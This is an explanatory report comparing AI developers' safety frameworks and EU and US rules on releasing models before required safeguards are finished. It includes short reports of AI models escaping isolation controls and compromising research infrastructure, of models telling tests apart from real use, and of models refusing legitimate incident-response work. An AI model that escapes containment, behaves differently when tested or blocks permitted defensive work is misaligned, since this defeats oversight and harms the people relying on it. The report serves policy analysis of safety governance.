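# Whether AI safety frameworks should allow safeguards to be designed during an emergency deployment

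## What does it mean to design a safeguard during an emergency deployment?

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it must do when it finds them. The risks usually covered are help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. The first framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The policies began as voluntary promises, and most still are. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have started to turn some of the practices into legal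 duties. OpenAI now keeps a second framework document that addresses its obligations under Californian and EU rules.

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have certain safeguards in place. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), monitor accounts, limit who gets access, and guard the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run a copy. The difficulty arises when a crisis comes before a required safeguard is ready.

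### The normal order of work

The companies' procedures differ in detail but share roughly the same steps in the same order. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with its thresholds. If the model has crossed one, the developer specifies and builds the safeguards the model needs, then tests them, often by red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system to find its weak points. Someone with authority then approves or refuses the release. At Google DeepMind, approval depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A governance body must judge the argument adequate before any outside release.

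The steps follow this sequence because engineers cannot say how strong a classifier must be until they know what the model can do, and whoever approves the release has little evidence to base the decision on until the test results are in.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 is a fairly clear example of designing safeguards during an emergency deployment. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the finding and said that, with the right tools, Astra could discover unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Between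 the two announcements, engineers had strengthened and tested the protections. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Even so, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at launch and planned to keep calibrating them. Google DeepMind also provides for changes to its safeguards after release. If any later adjustment counted as "designing during deployment", every developer would be doing it all the time. The distinction depends on what a developer can claim on the day of release. OpenAI claimed, rightly or wrongly, that Astra's safeguards already reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet its framework. In concurrent design,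 the developer starts or continues the rollout before it can make that claim, because a required safeguard is still incomplete.

### A scenario: the hospital attacks

In an invented case, attackers are disabling hospital networks, and a developer has an unreleased model that could help the hospitals find and repair the software flaws being exploited. The model can also find flaws for someone who wants to break in, so the developer's framework requires a misuse classifier for long automated tasks before release. The engineers need 20 more days to finish it. The classifier matters because a break-in can consist of several hundred steps that each look like ordinary maintenance, and a filter that reads one message at a time could miss the pattern.

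Both halves of the story are plausible. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which its researchers had used to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That autumn, the FBI said the SafePay gang had locked up the systems of at least 600 businesses and critical-infrastructure operators, according to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two Yale law students.

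The developer in the scenario has several ways to avoid the 20-day wait. One is to skip the step and give hospital security teams the model with no classifier for long tasks and no plan to add one. The Yale students propose something close to this for models already on the market. They want victims of an attack to have monitored access, without guardrails, for perhaps 72 hours.

The developer could shorten the step, for example by ending a round of red-teaming after one week when the plan called for three. Nobody would then know much about attacks that take longer than a week to find. Full-length testing can also miss dangerous abilities before release, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report.

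The developer could replace the classifier with another safeguard, such as giving access only to named hospital staff and having analysts read the log of every long task. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework allowed this kind of substitution if the faster or simpler measure gave the same level of assurance.

The developer could instead give the hospitals the model on the first day with a rough version of the classifier, and finish the classifier over the next 20 days while they use the model. This is concurrent design in the strict sense. The rough classifier is a provisional safeguard, which is one that the developer puts into use before its design and testing are complete.

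These options overlap in practice. A developer that skips a step will often say that it means to come back to it, which makes this concurrent design whether or not the developer uses the term. Substitution needs no exception if the developer has already designed and tested the substitute and the framework allows it, because the normal order has been followed. But a substitute invented after the attacks begin is a provisional safeguard like any other.

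### Three things that people call an emergency

The hospital attacks are an outside crisis, in which the model might reduce harm to people unconnected to the developer. Roughly similar cases have occurred. In October 2026 attackers hit OpenCode, a company that makes a coding tool, for 48 hours straight. Frontier models helped with the investigation at first but then began to refuse, because the work involved handling code that might be malicious, according to SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean report based on Axios. OpenCode then gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders a model with looser restrictions. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, had the same problem in July, when guardrails blocked its inquiry into a break-in, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). Hugging Face's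 security team turned to a Chinese model with openly available weights.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a general argument from this kind of pressure. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last, and concludes that defenders should get access to advanced models. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells those models, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. If attackers will have comparable tools in a few months, delaying access leaves defenders less time to use their advantage.

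These cases show that safeguards can have serious drawbacks in a crisis, but they don't show that releasing an unfinished system would have helped. OpenCode's obstacle was a working safeguard on a model already in use, and the remedy was a vetting programme that OpenAI had set up in advance. The timing was partly luck, because OpenCode had applied before the attack and its acceptance happened to arrive during it.

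A competitor's release differs from an outside crisis, even when a developer calls it an emergency. Waiting mainly hurts the developer, which may lose customers and influence, and there may be nobody whom the new model would protect. Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer adjust its safeguards because another developer has released a comparable system with weaker ones. The rationale is that holding back protects nobody if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. That may be right or wrong in a given case, but it is an argument about how much harm a release would add, and it doesn't depend on a crisis. A rival's careless release could arm real attackers, which would create an outside crisis, but the developer should then have to cite the attacks themselves. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed common rules to deal with the competitive pressure, according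 to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under these rules, developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before they passed each new capability threshold, so that careful developers would not lose commercially.

A developer's own system can also fail, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test, got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused the research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a narrower and more secure way of executing code, reviewed the paused work item by item, and over the following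 weeks defined stronger isolation rules, which it was still putting in place in mid-August. In September a model in training got through another gap in the network isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by ITHome.

Engineers in this position are designing safeguards in a hurry, and they may have no earlier plan for what they build. But the danger already exists, and a quick measure may reduce it without any new release. In the hospital case, the model is still unreleased, and releasing it quickly would expose people to a risk they do not yet face. An argument for repairing one's own failure quickly therefore does not justify releasing something new quickly.

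Such failures also give advocates of flexibility a fair point. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, used the lessons to build new tests and a monitor that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access. Some safeguards seem hard to design until somebody has used the system. But OpenAI learned this with a small group of internal users and made the fixes while access was paused.

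A system is harder to switch off when outsiders rely on it. Suppose the hospitals had been running the repair model for a year when someone found a way round its filters. Withdrawing the model would leave them exposed to the attackers, and a rough fix that night might be better than either a shutdown or a proper fix three weeks later. Whether to keep a system in use is therefore as real a question as whether to release it.

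### How far a decision can be reversed

"Deployment" covers several kinds of access, and mistakes are much easier to undo in some than in others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Internal use is the easiest to stop because the developer controls the machines and knows the users, but it can still cause harm, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

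In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected, vetted users. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of customers, and the other approved customers in the same programme were to get access over some weeks. If something goes wrong, the developer can close those users' accounts and telephone them. With a general release, such as Astra's, the developer can still add filters or shut the service down, but it knows far less about who is using the model and for what, and a shutdown will hurt many more people.

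Releasing a model's weights is close to irreversible. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), pointed out that a developer that controls every point of access can combine protections in the model, filters around it and monitoring of users, whereas open-weight models are hard to safeguard. METR also notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Designing safeguards during deployment therefore makes little sense for open-weight models, because a classifier finished on day 20 cannot protect against a copy that someone downloaded on day 1 and runs on their own computer.

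Revoking access does not undo what people have already done with the model. An attacker who gets a working exploit from it on the first afternoon still has that exploit after the developer closes the account. So a restricted release to hospital security teams is much easier to defend than a general one, but it is only partly reversible.

### The question and the main answers

When a framework requires a safeguard for some use of a model and the safeguard is unfinished, may the developer begin or continue that use because waiting would probably do serious harm to people outside the company? Anyone who says yes also has to say who decides, what protection must be in place in the meantime, and when the permission ends.

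One answer is that frameworks should never allow it, because a safeguard that can be skipped under pressure will be missing when it is most needed. The developer would finish the classifier first, and the hospitals would use other defences for 20 days. Another answer is that the developer may go ahead only under conditions set beforehand, which name the kind of crisis, the minimum protection, the person who approves and the date the exception lapses. The most permissive answer is to let the developer decide, because nobody can predict the next crisis and the people who know the model best should weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of release.

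## What do developers' safety frameworks say about emergencies and unfinished safeguards?

The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI have in force do not expressly permit safeguards to be designed during an emergency deployment, and neither do those that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025. Anthropic's first policy had an exception meant for emergencies far worse than an attack on hospitals, but the company later dropped it.

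When a safety framework doesn't mention emergencies, its ordinary release rules still apply. If those rules forbid release until a safeguard is ready, a developer that releases the model early in a crisis has broken its own policy. If they only call for executives to weigh risks against benefits, the executives can count the model's usefulness in the crisis as a benefit and don't need an exception. OpenAI's framework still contains bans, while Anthropic's has moved a long way towards the second approach.

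### Anthropic's emergency clause of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening these limits substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor like a rogue state was building up AI so fast that a global catastrophe was imminent. AI would also have to be useful in preventing the catastrophe. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

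The hospital attacks, though terrible, would not qualify. The clause was also tentative, since Anthropic described what it could envisage rather than what it was entitled to do. It set no minimum safeguard or end date and did not specify who would decide.

A less prominent passage in the same policy came closer to allowing safeguards to be designed during deployment. It covered a model already in use that proved more dangerous than tests had suggested. Anthropic would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If it found a safety emergency, it would quickly build the minimum extra safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, then investigate what had gone wrong. So in 2023 Anthropic accepted that engineers might have to build a safeguard while people were using the model, but only to continue service to those customers.

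### Interim measures, 2024 to 2026

Version 2 replaced this policy in October 2024 and omitted the emergency clause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, describes the notable changes in version 2 at some length but does not list the clause's removal.

Version 2 had a more practical rule for unfinished safeguards. Models above certain thresholds needed a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include stronger security for the weights and classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. If Anthropic could not implement these protections immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve an interim measure. It could be faster or simpler than the full safeguard but had to give the same assurance. They had to share the plan with the board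 and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic was to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until the full protections were ready.

This rule let engineers finish a required safeguard while customers used the model, with or without a crisis, but it did not allow weaker protection in the meantime. In the hospital case, it would exclude the rough classifier, which might miss a slow attack that the finished one would catch. Anthropic's own examples of interim measures included blocking some answers and sending certain requests to a weaker model. Blocking every long automated task might therefore satisfy the rule, but the hospitals want the model for long tasks.

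Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also includes plans, first published in October 2024, for responding when filters fail after release. Engineers would normally patch a new jailbreak. If they could not do so immediately, they would change the model's prompting to reinforce its safety limits until a patch was ready. This is a sensible provisional safeguard for a model in use, but Anthropic labelled the plans non-binding.

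### What version 3 put in place of the old rule

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it no longer thought one company could promise to keep the risk low by itself. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this had not happened yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

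Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains no emergency clause. Such a clause is much less necessary because the framework rarely requires a specific safeguard to be in place before a release. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail what protections future models will need, and it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". It prefers to ask for a strong argument that the model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

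Anthropic sets out its plans for better safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everything outside hackers had found through the company's reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set this goal in February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, had only moderate confidence that it could succeed, and met the goal on 6 October. Throughout this period, Anthropic had classifiers against biological weapons in use and was improving how it tested them while customers used its models. The policy would not have required the company to withdraw a model if the project had failed.

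The policy is firmer about protections that already exist. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. Version 3.4 has four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage their operators, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. If Anthropic were the developer in the hospital case, this policy would probably not require the unfinished classifier, although the company's usage rules or other policies might.

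#### Temporary departures from the plan

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. The report may cover safeguards already in place and ones the company plans "to implement shortly". Anthropic must either keep to the description or track any noteworthy departures and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard not to raise the risk significantly when it makes lasting changes, but this expectation doesn't apply to temporary ones.

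This is the closest Anthropic's current policy comes to permitting concurrent design. The company could describe a classifier as coming soon, find that it needed more time, go ahead with the release and disclose the delay in its next report, perhaps half a year later. The policy sets no limit on how long "temporary" may last. But this is hardly an emergency exception, since it does not mention crises or set conditions for departing from the plan. An engineer who was 20 days late for an ordinary reason could also rely on it.

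When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks within 30 days.

#### Who approves, and who checks

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any development or release plans that follow from it. They tell the board and the trust after deciding. The report must explain whether the models' benefits justify the risks. The two executives could conclude that helping the hospitals was worth the extra risk, write down their reasons and comply fully with the policy.

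Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the executives have already made their decision. Anthropic says it may later require the review to come before the board and the trust see the report, but for now outside reviewers can only criticise a hurried release, not delay it. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

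#### When Anthropic must wait

Version 3.4 contains two promises to delay, which apply to "highly capable" models, those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will delay until it can match or exceed those protections.

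Neither promise has an exception for a crisis. Read literally, the strictest part of the policy would therefore make the hospitals wait, but the looser parts would not.

It is hard to tell whether the promises now apply. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic stated in a share-offering document on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true. But the policy calls a model highly capable if it crosses the threshold, and it is unclear which model, if any, has done so. Even if one has, the duty to wait depends on what competitors are doing.

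Outsiders may also disagree with a developer about when its models crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's rules for High and Critical models

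OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) is stricter on paper. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model counts as Critical if it could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

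Before OpenAI deploys a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same standard applies during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. According to the framework's opening page, OpenAI will not deploy such models until it has built the safeguards, so designing them during deployment would break the rule.

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards should consist of, so its instruction was to halt further development until it had specified them. Read alone, this would let work resume once OpenAI had described the safeguards, even if it had not built them. The general rule for Critical models closes most of this loophole because it requires sufficient safeguards during development. But OpenAI does not have to publish the specification or let an outsider check it before work resumes.

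A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the policy sets no level of assurance for safeguards and so isn't much of a commitment. The critic seems right about the wording, since "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached and OpenAI decides for each release how to measure a safeguard and how well it must perform.

In the hospital case, this vagueness could have the same effect as an exception. Suppose OpenAI's tests rate the repair model as High. The framework lists three claims that can show protection against misuse: users can't get dangerous help out of the model, monitors catch abusers before they do too much harm, or the people with access are trustworthy. The developer must address every plausible known route to severe harm, but one of these claims can be enough for a given route. OpenAI could argue that named hospital staff will not attack hospitals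 and that analysts will read the logs. If its reviewers agreed, the classifier would no longer be required, and OpenAI could release the model to those staff without breaking any rule.

Making that argument would be legitimate if the evidence for it was good. But people hurrying to help could also use it to declare a gap closed without closing it. The framework has no separate category for a release whose safeguards are known to be incomplete, so a developer that admits the gap is in breach, while one that argues its safeguards are sufficient is not.

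#### Who can overrule whom

The reviewers belong to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that studies the test results and recommends what to do. It can support a release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or other conditions of access. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or their designee) appoints the group's members and can reject their advice. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk, but the board can reverse that decision.

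An emergency release could therefore go ahead over the group's objections without breaking procedure. Safeguards would still have to be sufficient, but the person who wanted the release would decide whether they were.

#### A fast track for reviews

OpenAI's framework has an emergency clause in an appendix. If a risk of severe harm "rapidly develops", someone can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. OpenAI gives the example of a change in its understanding of how safe a model is. The clause speeds up the review without changing the standard. It seems intended for containing a dangerous model, though it might also help a developer that needed a quick answer about the hospitals. The same version of the framework gave lower priority to safety drills, which OpenAI replaced with continuous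 red-teaming.

Under OpenAI's rule for models already in use, if the company finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its protections are sufficient. The rule sets no deadline for the review and does not require OpenAI to suspend the service meanwhile. If the hospitals had relied on the repair model for a year when its filters failed, OpenAI could have kept the model running while it repaired them overnight without clearly breaking this rule.

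#### The promised rewrite

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but it didn't. In August 2026 the company told reporters that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it designated Astra as Critical, in an announcement that still linked to the page introducing version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

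OpenAI has announced new rules in blog posts. In August it said that staff must pause suspicious activity by its strongest models if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. In its November post on managing risk, it said that it had introduced safety cases. As of that post, OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its framework, so version 2 is still the text outsiders can judge it against. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, was not written to replace version 2.

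### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to METR's comparison of company policies, one common element is a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the protections are ready. METR also notes that the policies differ in their details.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put further development or deployment on hold, or add other checks, if a model reached a warning level before its protections were ready. The aim was to ensure that no model with a dangerous capability was released without appropriate protections. The September 2025 version requires an adequate safety case for an outside release and has no exception for a crisis. However, "adequate" is about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently", and a safety case could be easier to make for a small group of hospital users than for the general public.

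Under Meta's 2025 framework, Meta would not release a high-risk model and would limit access to a core research team until it had reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk was critical, Meta would stop development. This left little room to release a high-risk model with a rough classifier as its safeguard, unless Meta was willing to rate the remaining risk as moderate.

xAI's 2025 framework had an emergency provision that worked in the opposite direction. Faced with an imminent catastrophe involving its systems, xAI could cut off user accounts or temporarily shut a system down until it had developed a more targeted response. Its engineers might well be designing a safeguard in an emergency, but with the system switched off.

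### Lower safeguards because a rival has lower ones

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is the most explicit permission to weaken safeguards in any of these policies. OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

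The clause can lead to the same release as an emergency exception would. Suppose a rival releases a comparable repair model with no filter for long tasks. OpenAI's rough classifier is more protective than no filter, so OpenAI might release its own model with the rough version if it could show that the overall risk would hardly change. That might be difficult if its model was better at hacking than the rival's, or easier to use. If OpenAI could show this, it would have no duty to finish the classifier. The clause has no end date and does not automatically restore the safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model.

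When OpenAI added the clause about rivals' releases, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This slightly overstates the change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set its limit on the risk that remained after safeguards, while High and Critical in version 2 describe what a model can do before safeguards are added. A High model with good safeguards might therefore have passed under the old rule too. The bigger change was that OpenAI allowed itself to match a careless rival, even if only partly.

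Similarly, a footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's framework said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.4 turns this into a procedure. When the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its own models add little to it, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of competitors. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This is a higher level of approval than OpenAI's clause requires, but Anthropic doesn't have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

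The 2025 policies of Google DeepMind and Meta had some of the same effects through different provisions. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its critical level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model could fall outside that level because something equally dangerous was already available.

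### The clauses side by side

The table includes the clauses that come closest to an emergency exception, even where they serve another purpose.

| Framework | Is there an emergency clause? | Who invokes it? | What must still be in place? | Is it disclosed? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023, replaced) | Yes, for an imminent global catastrophe | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Nothing specific | Publicly, as far as possible | No date set |
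| Anthropic, version 2 (2024, replaced) | No, but it allows interim measures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A measure that gives the same assurance | To the board and the trust | When the full safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No, but it allows temporary departures from described safeguards | Not stated | No fixed minimum for a temporary departure | Generally in the next Risk Report | "Temporary" has no set length |
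| OpenAI, version 2: fast track | Yes, but only for a quicker review | Not stated; the Safety Advisory Group does the review | The normal safeguards | No specific duty | The standard never changes |
| OpenAI, version 2: marginal-risk clause | No; a rival's conduct triggers it | OpenAI's leadership, through the normal process | Safeguards more protective than the rival's | Publicly | No date set |
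| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No | No exception to invoke | An adequate safety case | No exception to disclose | Not applicable |
| Meta (2025) | No | No exception to invoke | Protections that bring the risk down to moderate | No exception to disclose | Not applicable |
| xAI (2025) | Yes, for restricting or stopping a system | xAI | Not applicable, since access shrinks | To law enforcement where relevant | When a more targeted response is ready |

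Only version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force, combined a clause that could loosen protection with named decision-makers, a minimum level of protection and an end point for the loosening.

### Changing the policy instead of making an exception

A developer whose policy contains no exception can change the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period. In the hospital case, the board could approve a softer rule, and Anthropic could publish it and release the model the same day while complying with its policy. OpenAI sends proposed changes through the Safety Advisory Group to its leadership, as it does with other decisions, and its framework also sets no notice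 period.

Amending the framework is poorly suited to a 20-day problem, because an amendment covers every later model until somebody changes the text back, while an exception would cover one model for a limited time. In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished a round of testing for dangerous abilities three days late, having promised to test its models every three months. According to Anthropic, the extra days produced better tests and the risk was minimal. The company then extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. A longer interval may have been justified, but a three-day waiver would have left the three-month rule in place.

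In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that those protections had to meet. They no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill and access to steal the weights. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal the weights, and that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. This explanation is plausible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company corrected a badly drawn rule or relaxed the rule so that it could meet the deadline, because the published change looks the same either way.

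Readers can at least check whether amendments softened Anthropic's policy by comparing its versions. The changelog records nine between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on the changes since the previous report. By contrast, a temporary departure under version 3.4 needs no board vote, and the public may learn of it only months later.

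Developers can also revise their policies to make them tighter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that autumn that the company was considering another revision, to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. A developer can always do more than its policy requires. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company later delayed training its next model from November to January while it strengthened its safeguards.

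## What do laws and government rules allow in an emergency?

A developer can change its own policy overnight, but it is still bound by the law. Several laws and government rules have exceptions for urgent cases, written for regulated products, police forces, government agencies and weapons. The newer rules for frontier AI developers do not appear to contain a general emergency exception. The American rules mostly require a developer to follow its own framework, so whether it can legally design safeguards during an emergency deployment depends largely on what it has promised.

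### The EU's exception for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run the electricity supply. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

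Article 46 allows a system to be used before this assessment is complete. A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, may authorise a specific system in its own country if it receives a justified request. The reason must be exceptional and concern public security, people's lives or health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. Attacks on hospitals would presumably qualify. The permission lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

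This is narrower than concurrent design, because the authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's requirements. The formal assessment can be completed later, but the safeguards must already be in place. If the repair model in the hospital scenario counted as high-risk, an authority could approve it with a finished classifier and incomplete paperwork, but would have much more trouble approving it if the classifier still needed 20 days of engineering.

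Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request authorisation during or after the use if public security urgently requires it or there is a specific and imminent threat to life. Developers and ordinary hospitals don't have this option. If the market surveillance authority refuses the request, the users must stop at once and discard the results. Police can discard a list of suspects, but this remedy would work badly for the repair model because a hospital would hardly want to reopen a hole it had closed in its network.

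The exception in Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the main duties it is meant to relax do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change or postpone Article 46. For AI in regulated products, the emergency provisions of those other laws apply instead of Article 46.

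The postponement gave all providers of the listed systems 16 more months, whether or not anyone urgently needed their products. A case-by-case exception might have been enough. A system lawfully on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 46 would probably not help the developer in the hospital scenario. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and a tool for repairing software is not obviously on the high-risk list.

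### Facial recognition and the 24-hour rule

Article 5 of the Act sets a stricter procedure for real-time biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a police list. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

A judge or an independent administrative authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In a justified emergency, police may begin without approval if they request it within 24 hours, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

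Even in an emergency, *Recital 35*, as published by the European Commission, requires police to keep their use of the system to "the absolute minimum necessary", follow the safeguards in national law and explain why they could not ask for authorisation earlier. Before using the system, they must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, but they may register it in the EU's database later.

The 24-hour limit is harder to stretch than Article 46's "without undue delay", and the reviewer does not work for the police. But the rule only lets police start using the cameras before they have permission, not before the safeguards are finished. Deletion also works better as a remedy for a face match than it would for a hacking tool, because police can't recall an exploit.

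### Waivers for American government agencies

American rules go further and let officials waive the safeguard itself. Memorandum M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies, issued it on 3 April 2025, according to *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

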